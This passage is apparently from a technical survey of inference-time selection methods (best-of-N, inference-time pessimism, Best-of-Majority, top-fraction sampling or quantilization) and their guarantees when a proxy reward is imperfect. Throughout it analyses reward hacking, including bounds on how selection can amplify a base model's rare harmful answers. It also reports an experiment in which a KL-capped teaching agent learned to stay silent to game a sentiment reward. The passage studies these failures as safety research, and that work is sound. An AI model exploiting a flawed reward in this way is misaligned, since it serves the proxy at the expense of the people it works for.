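The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report it at the best β but fix best-of-N at 8,192 samples rather than tuning N. They say that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well. Tuning β also makes it easy to avoid doing worse than the base policy, since a very large β reproduces it. The 0.9% gain for Phi-3-Mini with OASST is about one standard error above the base policy.

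At the other extreme, a very small β should reproduce best-of-N in this set-up. The 10-point loss for Mistral-7B with ArmoRM therefore suggests that the β values tested didn't go low enough. Huang and colleagues warn that pessimism can be too conservative when a reward model already gives good answers low scores.

The experiments better support the claim about large N. With OASST on GSM8K and a tuned β, pessimism's accuracy kept rising or levelled off as N grew, while best-of-N's rose and then fell. The proxy reward also stopped rising under pessimism. Other values of β usually reduced the decline without removing it. For small β, accuracy sometimes dipped at small N, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the best-of-N fallback.

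They also ran a small test on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With 128 questions and five repetitions, the results were too noisy to separate the two methods. The experiments therefore don't show whether pessimism has the clear advantage that the theory predicts on tasks where very rare answers are much better than ordinary ones.

Hsu and colleagues try to avoid choosing one level of caution for all prompts by adapting the rule to each prompt's scores.

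### Keeping only frequent answers

A simpler form of pessimism is to ignore rare answers. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) propose drawing N answers, discarding any that make up less than a fraction α of the sample, and returning the highest-scoring answer that remains. They reason that a reward model has probably seen little training data on answers that the base policy rarely produces.

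This works because a small average squared error rules out large errors on frequent answers. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, every answer with a base probability of at least 1/40 has an error of at most 0.063. Best-of-N lacks this protection because a badly overrated answer can win even if it is sampled only once.

Di and colleagues assume that each prompt has exactly one best answer, so C is 1 divided by that answer's base probability. With α = 3/(4C), they prove that the regret is at most the error on the best answer's own score, plus a constant times ε√C, plus a term that shrinks exponentially as N grows. This takes about C samples, times a logarithmic factor, instead of √C/ε. The result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' lower bound, because with a single best answer the comparison policy can't depend on a series of increasingly rare answers.

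They formally define a method as "scaling-monotonic" if, for a fixed C, its regret becomes as small as desired for all sufficiently large N, provided that ε is small enough. Best-of-N does not meet this definition because, for any fixed ε above zero, there are problems on which its regret stays large as N grows. Majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer, fails even with a perfect score if a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

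Di and colleagues tested the method on MATH-500 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics and N = 500. They grouped solutions by their final answer and gave each group its average score:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.003 (at least 2 appearances) | 86.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.015 (at least 8 appearances) | 87.4% |
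| Majority voting | 86.4% |

Removing answers that appeared only once was enough to recover most of the loss. At the best threshold tested, the advantage over majority voting was only five questions out of 500. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, best-of-N tended to get worse as N rose towards 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady and was ahead from N = 200.

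The method works only when answers repeat. Sampled essays on the same topic are almost never identical, so each would appear once and the threshold would remove all of them or none. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses random network distillation to estimate how familiar an answer is. One network learns to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. The paper treats answers with large prediction errors as unlike the training examples and lowers their scores accordingly. On GSM8K, giving this penalty a weight of about 0.6 to 0.8 worked better at most values of N than using the reward score or the penalty alone. Adding chi-squared regularization to the familiarity penalty left stability about the same.

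## Win rate and sampling from the top fraction

Huang and colleagues' case against best-of-N depends on measuring success by expected true reward and the quality of the score by average squared error. In a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Sriraman and Block replace both measures and find that best-of-N, with a well-chosen N, comes close to the best that any rule can guarantee. Block is an author of both papers.

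### Win rate and ranking error

The win rate of a rule is the probability that its answer has a higher true reward than a fresh draw from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. The base policy's win rate is therefore 50%. If we rank the base policy's answers by true reward, the win rate is also the average percentile of the answers the rule returns. With an exact score and no ties, best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N+1), which is 91% for N = 10 and 99% for N = 100.

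The pairwise ranking error, ε_pw, is how often the proxy reward and the true reward disagree about which of two random base-policy answers is better. A reversed order counts as a full error, and a tie under only one reward counts as half. In the earlier five-answer example, the ranking error is zero for the first proxy and 0.32 for the second, which ranks the worst answer first.

Sriraman and Block argue that these measures fit how people build and test reward models. Developers train the models on comparisons between answers, and evaluators often report the rate at which a judge prefers one system's answers to another's. Nobody observes a numerical true reward in either case, so it is unclear whether one exists beyond the order it gives. Like best-of-N, ranking error also ignores the scale of the scores, whereas squared error depends on it.

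A proxy can have a small ranking error and a large squared error, or the reverse. Exact scores multiplied by 10 have no ranking error but can have a large squared error. For the reverse, suppose half of the answers are worth 1, the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 0.005, and each score is off by 0.01 in a random direction. The average squared error is only 0.0001, but the ranking error is 12.5%, because the proxy shuffles answers that are equal or nearly equal in quality.

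### How much of a comparison policy is out of reach

To measure how hard a comparison policy is to match, Sriraman and Block use its E_M divergence. The earlier definition amounts to counting only the part of the density ratio w above a threshold M:

E_M = E_ref[max(0, w − M)].

A policy that always returns one of the truly best tenth of answers has w = 10 for each of them. With M = 5, the divergence is 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 0.5. A rule that makes no answer more than 5 times as likely can return these answers at most half of the time, so it cannot match the other half of the policy's probability. With M = 10 or more, the divergence is zero.

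Sriraman and Block consider the chi-squared divergence a less natural choice, because the earlier analysis used it only to pair with squared error in the Cauchy–Schwarz step. It is still connected to E_M. Since max(0, w − M) is never more than w²/(4M), a policy with coverage coefficient C has an E_M of at most C/(4M).

### The bound for best-of-N

The proxy win rate can differ from the true win rate only because of pairs that the two rewards rank differently. Best-of-N makes each answer at most N times as likely, so these pairs become at most N times as common. The two win rates therefore differ by at most N·ε_pw.

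The rest of the proof again imagines a procedure that imitates the comparison policy with its density ratio capped at M. The cap costs at most E_M, ranking errors under the capped policy cost at most M·ε_pw, and N samples are too few for the imitation with probability of about e^(−N/M). Best-of-N has at least as high a proxy reward as the imitation on the same samples. For every M, the result is

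win-rate regret ≤ E_M + (M + N)·ε_pw + ½·e^(−N/M).

Sriraman and Block set M to N/log(1/ε_pw). Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then at most N times the ranking error, plus the share of the comparison policy that is out of reach at N.

If the comparison policy returns a random answer from the truly best tenth, its win rate is 95%. With ε_pw = 0.001 and N = 40, the bound is 0.059, so best-of-40 has a win rate of at least 89%. At N = 1,000, the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees any minimum win rate.

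A matching lower bound shows that no rule can have a much better guarantee. For any rule and any ranking error ε_pw below ½, there is a problem on which the regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of M·ε_pw + E_M. In the construction, the proxy gives every answer the same score, while the true reward is 1 for a hidden group of answers and 0 for the rest.

Suppose this group has a base probability of 1%, which keeps the ranking error just below 0.01. For any rule, there is a set of answers with at least half of the total base probability that become at most twice as likely. If the group lies in that set, the rule returns it at most 2% of the time. A comparison policy that makes the group 50 times as likely returns it 50% of the time, so the win-rate regret is ½ · (0.50 − 0.02) = 0.24. The construction requires each individual answer to have zero base probability, which is nearly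 true of long texts but not of short factual answers.

Best-of-N also needs few samples by this standard. If the comparison policy makes the best thousandth of answers 1,000 times as likely, any rule that returns one of its own samples needs at least 3,900 samples to reduce the regret to 0.01, even with an exact score.

### What win rate leaves out

A lost comparison lowers the win rate by the same amount however bad the losing answer is. Suppose a proxy ranks every answer correctly except one in 100,000, which is the worst answer but gets the top score. The ranking error is 0.00002. Best-of-100 returns this answer 0.1% of the time, which lowers its win rate from 99.0% to 98.9%, whether the answer is clumsy or tells the user to take a fatal dose of a medicine.

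Expected true reward can differ greatly between the two cases. If the true rewards of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bad answer has a true reward of −10,000, a single base-policy draw averages 0.4 and best-of-100 averages −9.0. An operator who looked only at win rate would strongly prefer best-of-100.

Sriraman and Block explain that earlier lower bounds relied on rare answers with extreme rewards, which hardly affect win rate. They also prove that when true reward has no maximum, no algorithm can guarantee a limit on expected-reward regret from a small ranking error alone. Multiplying all true rewards by a million does not change the ranking error or any density ratio, but it makes the regret a million times as large. Win rate is therefore a better guide for tasks such as casual writing help, where no answer is much worse than useless, than for tasks where a single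 answer can do serious damage.

### A penalty that produces top-fraction sampling

Best-of-N with a large N can still reward hack under win rate. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block look for the policy that maximizes

E_π[r̂] − R · E_M(π‖π_ref),

where scores lie between 0 and R. The solution is exactly top-fraction sampling from the top 1/M.

Exceeding a ratio of M never helps, because moving probability to an answer already at M gains at most R per unit of probability and adds a penalty of R per unit. Below M there is no penalty, so the policy should give the highest-scoring answer the full ratio of M, then the next highest, and so on until it runs out of probability, which happens after the top 1/M of answers.

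With four equally likely answers that score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, setting M = 2 gives the top two a probability of one half each. The expected score is 0.8 and the penalty is zero. Always returning the top answer would raise the score to 1, but its ratio of 4 would incur a penalty of 0.5. If the weight on the penalty is less than R, exceeding the cap can be worth the penalty, and the solution can be more complicated.

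Jessica Taylor had already reached the same rule in her 2016 workshop paper on quantilization, which Sriraman and Block do not cite. She proved that top-fraction sampling achieves the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same limit on the density ratio, as the online post *when to use quantilization* explains. She limited the ratio to control harm. According to MIRI, sampling from the top 1% causes at most 100 times the expected harm of the base policy. Sriraman and Block add the link to the E_M penalty and the guarantee on win rate.

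### Stability as N grows

In practice, the operator draws N answers and returns a random one from the best N/M of them, rounded up. If N is no larger than M, this is simply best-of-N. Beyond that point, more samples make the estimate of the top fraction more accurate without making selection stronger, and no answer ever becomes more than M times as likely. The proof gives

win-rate regret ≤ E_M + 2M·ε_pw + 1/(N+1).

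The next table compares this with the best-of-N bound, again with the truly best tenth as the comparison policy, M = 10 and ε_pw = 0.001:

| N | 10 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for best-of-N | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 10.0 |
| Bound for the top tenth | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At N = 10 the rules are identical, so the difference in that column comes only from the proofs.

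The operator still has to choose M well. In the earlier example, where 1% of answers are flawed, accuracy for large N approaches 98% with M = 2 and 90% with M = 10, but with M = 100 it falls from the 93% of best-of-6 to zero as N grows. As with inference-time pessimism, the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, but accuracy can still fall, and with M = 100 the guarantee is too weak to rule out zero accuracy. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where stability doesn't matter, since both rules need tuning.

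They also state that the sampled rule is within 1/N of exact top-fraction sampling in total variation distance, the share of probability on which two policies differ. This bound is too low. With N = 100 and M = 10, about 12% of the returned answers come from outside the true top tenth, more than the 1% this bound allows. Most of them fall just outside, so the win rate against the base policy drops only slightly.

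Near misses can matter more against another opponent, such as the stronger model that many benchmarks use for comparison. The opponent's answers may cluster around the threshold, and the last term of the bound then becomes √(M/N). The other terms grow by a factor of L, the largest density ratio of the opponent to the base policy. L can be very large for long answers.

### An example where the chi-squared rule does much worse

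Sriraman and Block prove that top-fraction sampling can beat the chi-squared rule on win rate by any factor one likes, even with the best β. Their construction uses three answers and looks like this with one choice of numbers:

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Good | 9.99% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Flawed | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The ranking error is only 0.0002 because the proxy misplaces only the flawed answer. Sampling from the top tenth returns the flawed answer 0.1% of the time and has a win-rate regret of 0.001 against always returning the good answer.

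The flawed answer scores 100 times as high as the good one, so the chi-squared rule often returns the flawed answer when β is small and ordinary answers when β is large. At the best β, about 0.0011, the rule still returns the flawed answer 9% of the time and has a regret of 0.086, about 90 times the regret of sampling from the top tenth. Best-of-N has its lowest regret, 0.007, at an N of about 60.

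The chi-squared rule also does about 90 times worse on expected true reward here, so the choice of success measure doesn't explain the gap. The cause is the scale of the scores. The average squared error is 0.32, far too large for Huang and colleagues' theorem to give a useful guarantee. If we replace the scores with their ranks, giving tied answers the middle of their range, the good answer scores 0.95 and the flawed one nearly 1. The chi-squared rule with β = 0.05 then returns the flawed answer 0.11% of the time, almost as rarely as top-fraction sampling does.

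### The price of mild selection with an exact score

A cap on the density ratio is expensive when right answers are rare and the score is exact. Suppose a proof checker gives right answers a score of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the base policy is right once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-5,000 fails only if all its samples are wrong, so it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.999^5,000 = 99.3%.

Picking at random from the top 1% of samples gives a right answer only 10% of the time. With 5,000 samples, the top 1% contains all of the roughly five right answers, but also about 45 wrong ones. Drawing more samples increases both numbers in proportion, so the success rate stays at 10%.

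The E_M divergence gives the exact loss in accuracy from the cap. A policy that returns only right answers has a ratio of 1,000 on those answers, so with M = 100 the divergence is 0.001 × (1,000 − 100) = 0.9, and accuracy must fall at least 90 percentage points short of 100%. Any rule with the same cap has the same limit, including soft best-of-N and the chi-squared rule with a fixed β.

Raising M to 1,000 removes the limit, but the sampled rule then needs far more samples than best-of-N. With 5,000 samples, it succeeds about 82% of the time, because the sample often contains fewer than five right answers and wrong ones fill the rest of the top five places. With 100,000 samples, it succeeds about 96% of the time. When the score is exact, mild selection has no errors to protect against, so this loss is unnecessary.

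### Why the two papers do not contradict each other

The papers make different assumptions about the score, and each finds the best rule for its own assumptions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their results are:

| Measure of success | Known about the score | Best guarantee for any rule | Best-of-N with the best N | Rules that match the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | Average squared error, ε² | ε√C | (C·ε²)^(1/3) | Inference-time pessimism |
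| Win rate | Ranking error, ε_pw | √(C·ε_pw) | √(C·ε_pw) | Top-fraction sampling and best-of-N |

The earlier three-answer problem that was hard for best-of-100 fits both rows. Its ranking error is 0.001, ten times its average squared error, because the proxy ranks the overrated answer above the best one. With C = 10, both papers therefore give best-of-N a rate of 0.10. They compare that rate with different standards, 0.032 when only the squared error is known and 0.10 when only the ranking error is known.

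For right-or-wrong answers, win rate is half the accuracy plus a constant, so the two measures rank all rules in the same order. This fits Huang and colleagues' result that best-of-N is nearly optimal on such tasks.

The chi-squared rule can also match the best rate for win rate if it uses ranks. If we measure true reward by rank, its expected value is the win rate. An answer's true rank and proxy rank differ by at most the share of opponents for which the two rewards disagree, so the average squared error in ranks is at most ε_pw. The earlier bound of 2ε√C for the ideal chi-squared policy then becomes 2√(C·ε_pw). Top-fraction sampling is simpler and reaches the same rate. But ranks don't show how bad the worst answers are, so an operator who cares about that can't use ranks alone.

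## When the base policy can itself produce harm

Mild selection keeps the returned answers close to the base policy, which protects users only if the base policy is safe. A language model may occasionally recommend a fatal dose of a medicine or give usable instructions for a crime. Let p be the probability that the base policy gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, and let q be that probability after selection. If we limit selection strength, how tightly this limits q depends on how we measure that strength.

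### How far selection can raise the probability of harm

If a rule makes no answer more than M times as likely, it can't make the harmful answers as a group more than M times as likely:

q ≤ M·p.

Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the base policy produces a harmful answer with probability p, best-of-N therefore returns one with probability at most N·p. The exact worst case is 1 − (1−p)^N, which is slightly lower when N·p is small. It occurs when the score ranks every harmful answer above every harmless one, so that best-of-N returns a harmful answer whenever it draws one.

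The cap from the chi-squared divergence uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again. Let w be an answer's density ratio, and let z be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Under the base policy w averages 1 and z averages p, so

q − p = E_ref[(w − 1)·(z − p)].

The average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence D, and the average of (z − p)² is p(1−p). Therefore

q ≤ p + √(p(1−p)·D).

For the KL divergence, the cap comes from the data-processing inequality: sorting answers into groups can't increase the divergence between two distributions. With two groups, harmful and harmless, this gives

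q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ KL.

The cap is the largest q that satisfies the inequality. A simpler, slightly looser bound is q ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/p).

Best-of-1,000 has a maximum ratio of 1,000, a chi-squared divergence of 499 and a KL divergence of 5.91 nats. Each number gives a different cap on harm:

| Base probability of harm | Cap from maximum ratio | Cap from chi-squared | Cap from KL |
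|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 2.2% | 48% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.07% | 32% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.002% | 23% |

Each cap is the worst case over all rules with the same value of that measure. When p is one in a million, a rule that returns a harmful answer 48% of the time and otherwise samples normally has the same KL divergence as best-of-1,000. Best-of-1,000 also obeys the first cap, so its probability of harm never exceeds 0.1%. The KL cap matters when the operator controls only the KL divergence, as with a model trained with a KL penalty. This cap falls very slowly as the base policy gets safer, and only halves when p drops from one in a million to one in a trillion.

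### When the score ranks harmful answers low

The caps allow for a score that favors harm. A reward model may well do the opposite, since people tend to mark harmful answers down. Let h(u) be the probability that an answer at rank u is harmful. The average of h over all ranks is p, and after best-of-N the probability of harm is

q = ∫₀¹ h(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

This is the earlier formula for expected true reward with h in place of Q. For top-fraction sampling, q is the average of h over the top 1/M.

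Suppose the base policy gives a harmful answer with probability p. If harmful answers are equally common at every rank, selecting the top-ranked of N samples leaves the probability of harm at p. If they are spread evenly over the lower half of the ranking, it falls to p/2^(N−1), so best-of-16 reduces a probability of one in a million to about one in 33 billion.

A few exceptions can undo this. Suppose that 99% of the harmful answers are spread over the lower half, but the other 1% get the highest scores of all:

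| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm relative to the base policy | 1 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 10 |

Selection makes this system safer up to N = 100 and more dangerous after that. In general, if a share s of the harmful answers gets the very highest reward scores, best-of-N returns harmful answers as often as the base policy does when N is about 1/s.

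### Taylor's limit on expected cost

An operator often can't say in advance which answers are harmful, let alone how the score ranks them. Jessica Taylor's 2016 argument for top-fraction sampling deals with this case. Give each answer a hidden cost c, the damage that the proxy reward leaves out. Assume only that c is never negative and that it averages k under the base policy. A rule with maximum density ratio M then has an expected cost of

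E_ref[w·c] ≤ M·k.

For example, if one answer in a million has a cost of 10,000 and the rest have none, the average cost k is 0.01, and sampling from the top 1% has an expected cost of at most 1. The limit holds for every cost function with that average, including ones nobody has thought of.

No rule with a higher maximum density ratio can match this guarantee. Suppose a rule returns some answer a with t times the base policy's probability, and the hidden cost falls entirely on that answer, with c(a) = k/π_ref(a). The base policy's expected cost is k, but the rule's is t·k. The largest density ratio therefore determines the tightest bound a rule can guarantee on expected cost, and top-fraction sampling earns the most proxy reward for a given ratio. A rule that returns an answer the base policy never produces has no guarantee. *when to use quantilization* points out that maximizing the score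 minus a penalty for improbable answers can also fail badly, because such a rule tends to settle on one answer, whose density ratio may be very large.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares random selection to picking from a heap of apples with one rotten one, where a random pick is very likely safe. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses the same idea to bound the regret of an agent that explores a set of states, each with an observed reward between 0 and 1, and then settles in one. Suppose that 0.1% of the states are corrupt, so their observed reward may be false, and that at least a share 1 − t of all states has an observed reward of t or more. With a threshold of t = 0.968, at least 3.2% of the states pass, and at most 3.2% of those are corrupt. An agent that picks at random among the passing states has a regret of at most 0.06. Under the same conditions, an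 agent that chooses the highest observed reward can have a regret close to 1.

The guarantee depends on bad options having a small share of the distribution being sampled, so it matters what the agent randomizes over. In another example from that paper, nearly all actions lead to a single corrupt state. An agent that picks a random action almost always ends up there, whereas one that picks randomly between the two available states does so half the time.

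### How rare harm is under real base policies

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training, without using tricks to get around that training. They first took one answer per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

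| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column also shows that in the worst case, where the score ranks harmful answers first, best-of-10,000 with Llama-3.1-8B would answer 74% of these requests harmfully. Part of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes, however. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

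Plain sampling needs many samples to show that harm is rare. If n samples contain no harmful answer, the probability of harm could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million therefore takes about three million harmless samples for a single prompt. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing answers from a different distribution, in which harm is more common, and weighting each answer by its probability under the base policy divided by its probability under that distribution. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample only from the original model, but periodically shift effort towards partial answers that look more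 likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

An estimate for one prompt also says little about the next. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. If a system gives one answer to each of n prompts with harm probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

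1 − (1−p₁)·(1−p₂)·…·(1−pₙ).

A few prompts can supply nearly all of this risk. If 9,999 prompts each have a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer and one prompt has a 10% chance, the total risk is 10%. At worst, best-of-N raises each prompt's probability of a safe answer to the power N, which gives the same risk as giving N unselected answers to every prompt. In this example, best-of-16 could raise the total risk to 81%.

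Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such risks from small tests. They estimated the probability p of harm for each test prompt, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to larger numbers of prompts. The extrapolation assumes that −log(−log p) for the most dangerous of n prompts rises linearly with log n, as extreme value theory suggests under fairly general conditions.

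Researchers used tests on 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts was too low 72% of the time. The better method's average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), and an error in p changes the cap N·p by the same factor. Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful text rather than of harm in general, and the method assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

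### When the base policy only imitates a trusted one

The ratio caps compare the returned answers with the model that the system samples from, but the operator may trust the people the model learned to imitate rather than the model itself. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, considers a base policy trained on human text and prompted to act as a good person. It warns that harder selection reaches rarer outputs, which may imitate a deceptive AI instead of a capable human. It concludes that selection adds danger to the extent that it adds capability.

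Training a model to imitate people doesn't rule out harmful actions that people never take. It reduces KL(people‖model), which penalizes the model heavily for excluding things people do but hardly at all for allowing things they never do. If people never take some action and the model takes it 0.1% of the time, that adds only about 0.001 nats to the divergence. Best-of-1,000 sampling would then take the action about 63% of the time if the reward score mistakenly ranked it highest.

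*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result about an idealized imitator. The imitator considers every computable explanation of how people behave and halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its program. For any program that predicts people well, there is another that adds an instruction to switch to pursuing reward once some unprecedented event happens. The two programs make the same predictions until then, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the imitator must give the switching behavior a probability of at least roughly 2^(−Δ). A policy that switches is therefore only about Δ·log 2 nats away from the imitator, even if the people it imitates would never act that way.

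More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The instruction has to describe the event, the reward and a search for good policies. If that took 100 bits, the switch would require a KL divergence of 69 nats, far more than the 5.9 nats from a single best-of-1,000 selection. But the theorem covers an agent's whole lifetime, and KL divergences add up over independent selections, so twelve best-of-1,000 selections would reach 71 nats.

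Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral as the base policy. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. They capped the KL divergence for the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats. The agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. It used most of its KL budget early on to establish the silence, and staying silent after that added little divergence. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated the base policy's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

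By the KL cap, if an agent always shows a behavior and its KL divergence from the base policy is 10 nats, the behavior must have a base probability of at least e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even that share of the real conversations behind the training data. The base model apparently gave some probability to a simple behavior that its human examples did not contain, and training led the agent to it. Silence happened to be simple, but the experiment did not test the theory's broader claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general.

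One proposed remedy is an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, so any cap on the KL divergence or density ratio relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator with a practical amount of computation.

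### Hidden benefits

Taylor's argument also depends on the hidden cost having a lower limit. It needs no upper limit, provided very costly answers are rare enough to keep the average small. But if some answers have large hidden benefits, these can offset serious harm from others and keep the average low. Suppose one in 1,000 base-policy answers has a hidden cost of 1,000 and another one in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the average cost is zero. If the top 1% by score contains all of the harmful answers and none of the beneficial ones, sampling from it has an expected hidden cost of 100.

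Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what remains of the guarantee. If no answer has a hidden benefit above b, the expected hidden cost of top-fraction sampling is at most

M·k + (M−1)·b.

With M = 100, allowing for hidden benefits of 0.01 weakens the guarantee by 0.99. If hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only copying the base policy exactly has any guarantee. If costs are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base policy or always taking the top-scored option, never from a fraction in between.

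The theory poorly predicted the results of Carey's small experiments, which trained agents on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In all three, imitating only the top-scored demonstrations beat training an agent to maximize the misleading reward. This selective imitation clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations only in a hopping-robot task, where it used the top 1%. It did somewhat worse than imitating them all in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee.

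### Many uses and many steps

A cap that looks safe for one answer may not be safe for a whole deployment. If best-of-1,000 raises the probability of harm from one in a million to 0.1%, then over 10,000 independent uses the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − 0.999^10,000 = 99.995%,

compared with 1% for the base policy. The expected number of harmful answers is 10 instead of 0.01. That is still a factor of 1,000, so Taylor's limit holds for the total, but the total is no longer small. To be sure of keeping the expected number below 0.01 over these 10,000 uses, the operator would need M = 1, which means no selection at all.

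The limit can fail when harm depends on a combination of choices. MIRI mentions that Taylor found ordinary top-fraction sampling to behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan consists of six steps that each look harmless, and the base policy takes each with probability 1/10, so it carries out the full plan one time in a million. If a system samples from the top tenth at every step and these steps score highest, it carries out the plan every time. A ratio of M at each of H steps compounds to M^H, which is 10⁶ here. Best-of-10 sampling at each step takes each harmful step 65% of the time and completes the plan 7.6% of the time.

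Selecting among whole plans avoids the compounding. A maximum ratio of 10 then limits the harmful plan's probability to 10 in a million, however many steps it has. But the same limit applies to good plans. If the only successful plan also needs six steps with a probability of 1/10 each, selecting from the top tenth of whole plans finds it at most 10 times in a million, while selecting at each step could find it every time.

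If the total penalty is the sum of penalties for the situations the system passes through, a middle course is to limit how much more often the system enters each situation than the base policy does. Limiting this ratio to M keeps the expected total within M times the base policy's, but enforcing the limit requires a good model of where each step leads.

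## Estimating the right strength from data

The guarantees so far depend on things an operator usually doesn't know but can try to measure, such as the size of the reward error or the shape of the rank curve. Methods for measuring them differ mainly in whether they need true-reward labels, which are expensive wherever a computer can't check the answers.

### One labelled pool covers every smaller budget

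An operator who knows the true rewards of a pool of K answers doesn't need to run best-of-N separately for each N. Sort the pool from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and let r(j) be the true reward of the answer in place j. If we draw N of the K answers at random, answer j wins when we draw it and the other N − 1 all come from the j − 1 answers below it. The expected true reward is therefore the sum over j of

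r(j) · (j−1 choose N−1) / (K choose N).

Gui and colleagues use this formula for their measurements on real answers. For the five answers scored twice at the start, it gives:

| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proxy | 0.520 | 0.615 | 0.655 | 0.680 | 0.700 |
| Second proxy | 0.520 | 0.505 | 0.450 | 0.380 | 0.300 |

With the second proxy, every step up in N makes the result worse, so the best choice is not to select at all.

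### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues use calculus to look for the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to ranks, and searches for the strength at which a small increase neither helps nor harms.

For best-of-N, treat N as a continuous number. The density of the winner's rank is N·u^(N−1), and its derivative with respect to N is (1 + N·log u)·u^(N−1). The threshold therefore satisfies

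∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N·log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + N·log u is positive when the rank u is above e^(−1/N) and negative when it is below. With N = 10, that cutoff is 0.905, so a slightly larger N moves probability from the lower 90.5% of answers to the top 9.5%. At the threshold value of N, the gain and loss in true reward from this shift cancel.

For the earlier proxy, which sorts 99% of answers correctly but puts worthless ones in the top 1%, the condition becomes 1/(N(N+1)) = −log 0.99, which gives N = 9.5. The direct calculation showed that N = 9 and N = 10 are equally good.

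For soft best-of-N, HedgeTune keeps N fixed and adjusts β, which controls how hard the method selects. Selecting harder helps as long as higher-ranked answers within a sample tend to have higher true rewards, with each answer weighted by its chance of selection. The best β is where the weighted covariance between rank and true reward averages zero across samples.

The search relies on Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as N increases, but the theorem does not hold in every case. In the earlier counterexample, accuracy peaks at N = 3, falls to a minimum near N = 45 and then rises again. Both turning points satisfy the equation, so a root-finder could return the minimum, where accuracy is 5%. Calculating the expected true reward at every N from the same labels avoids this risk.

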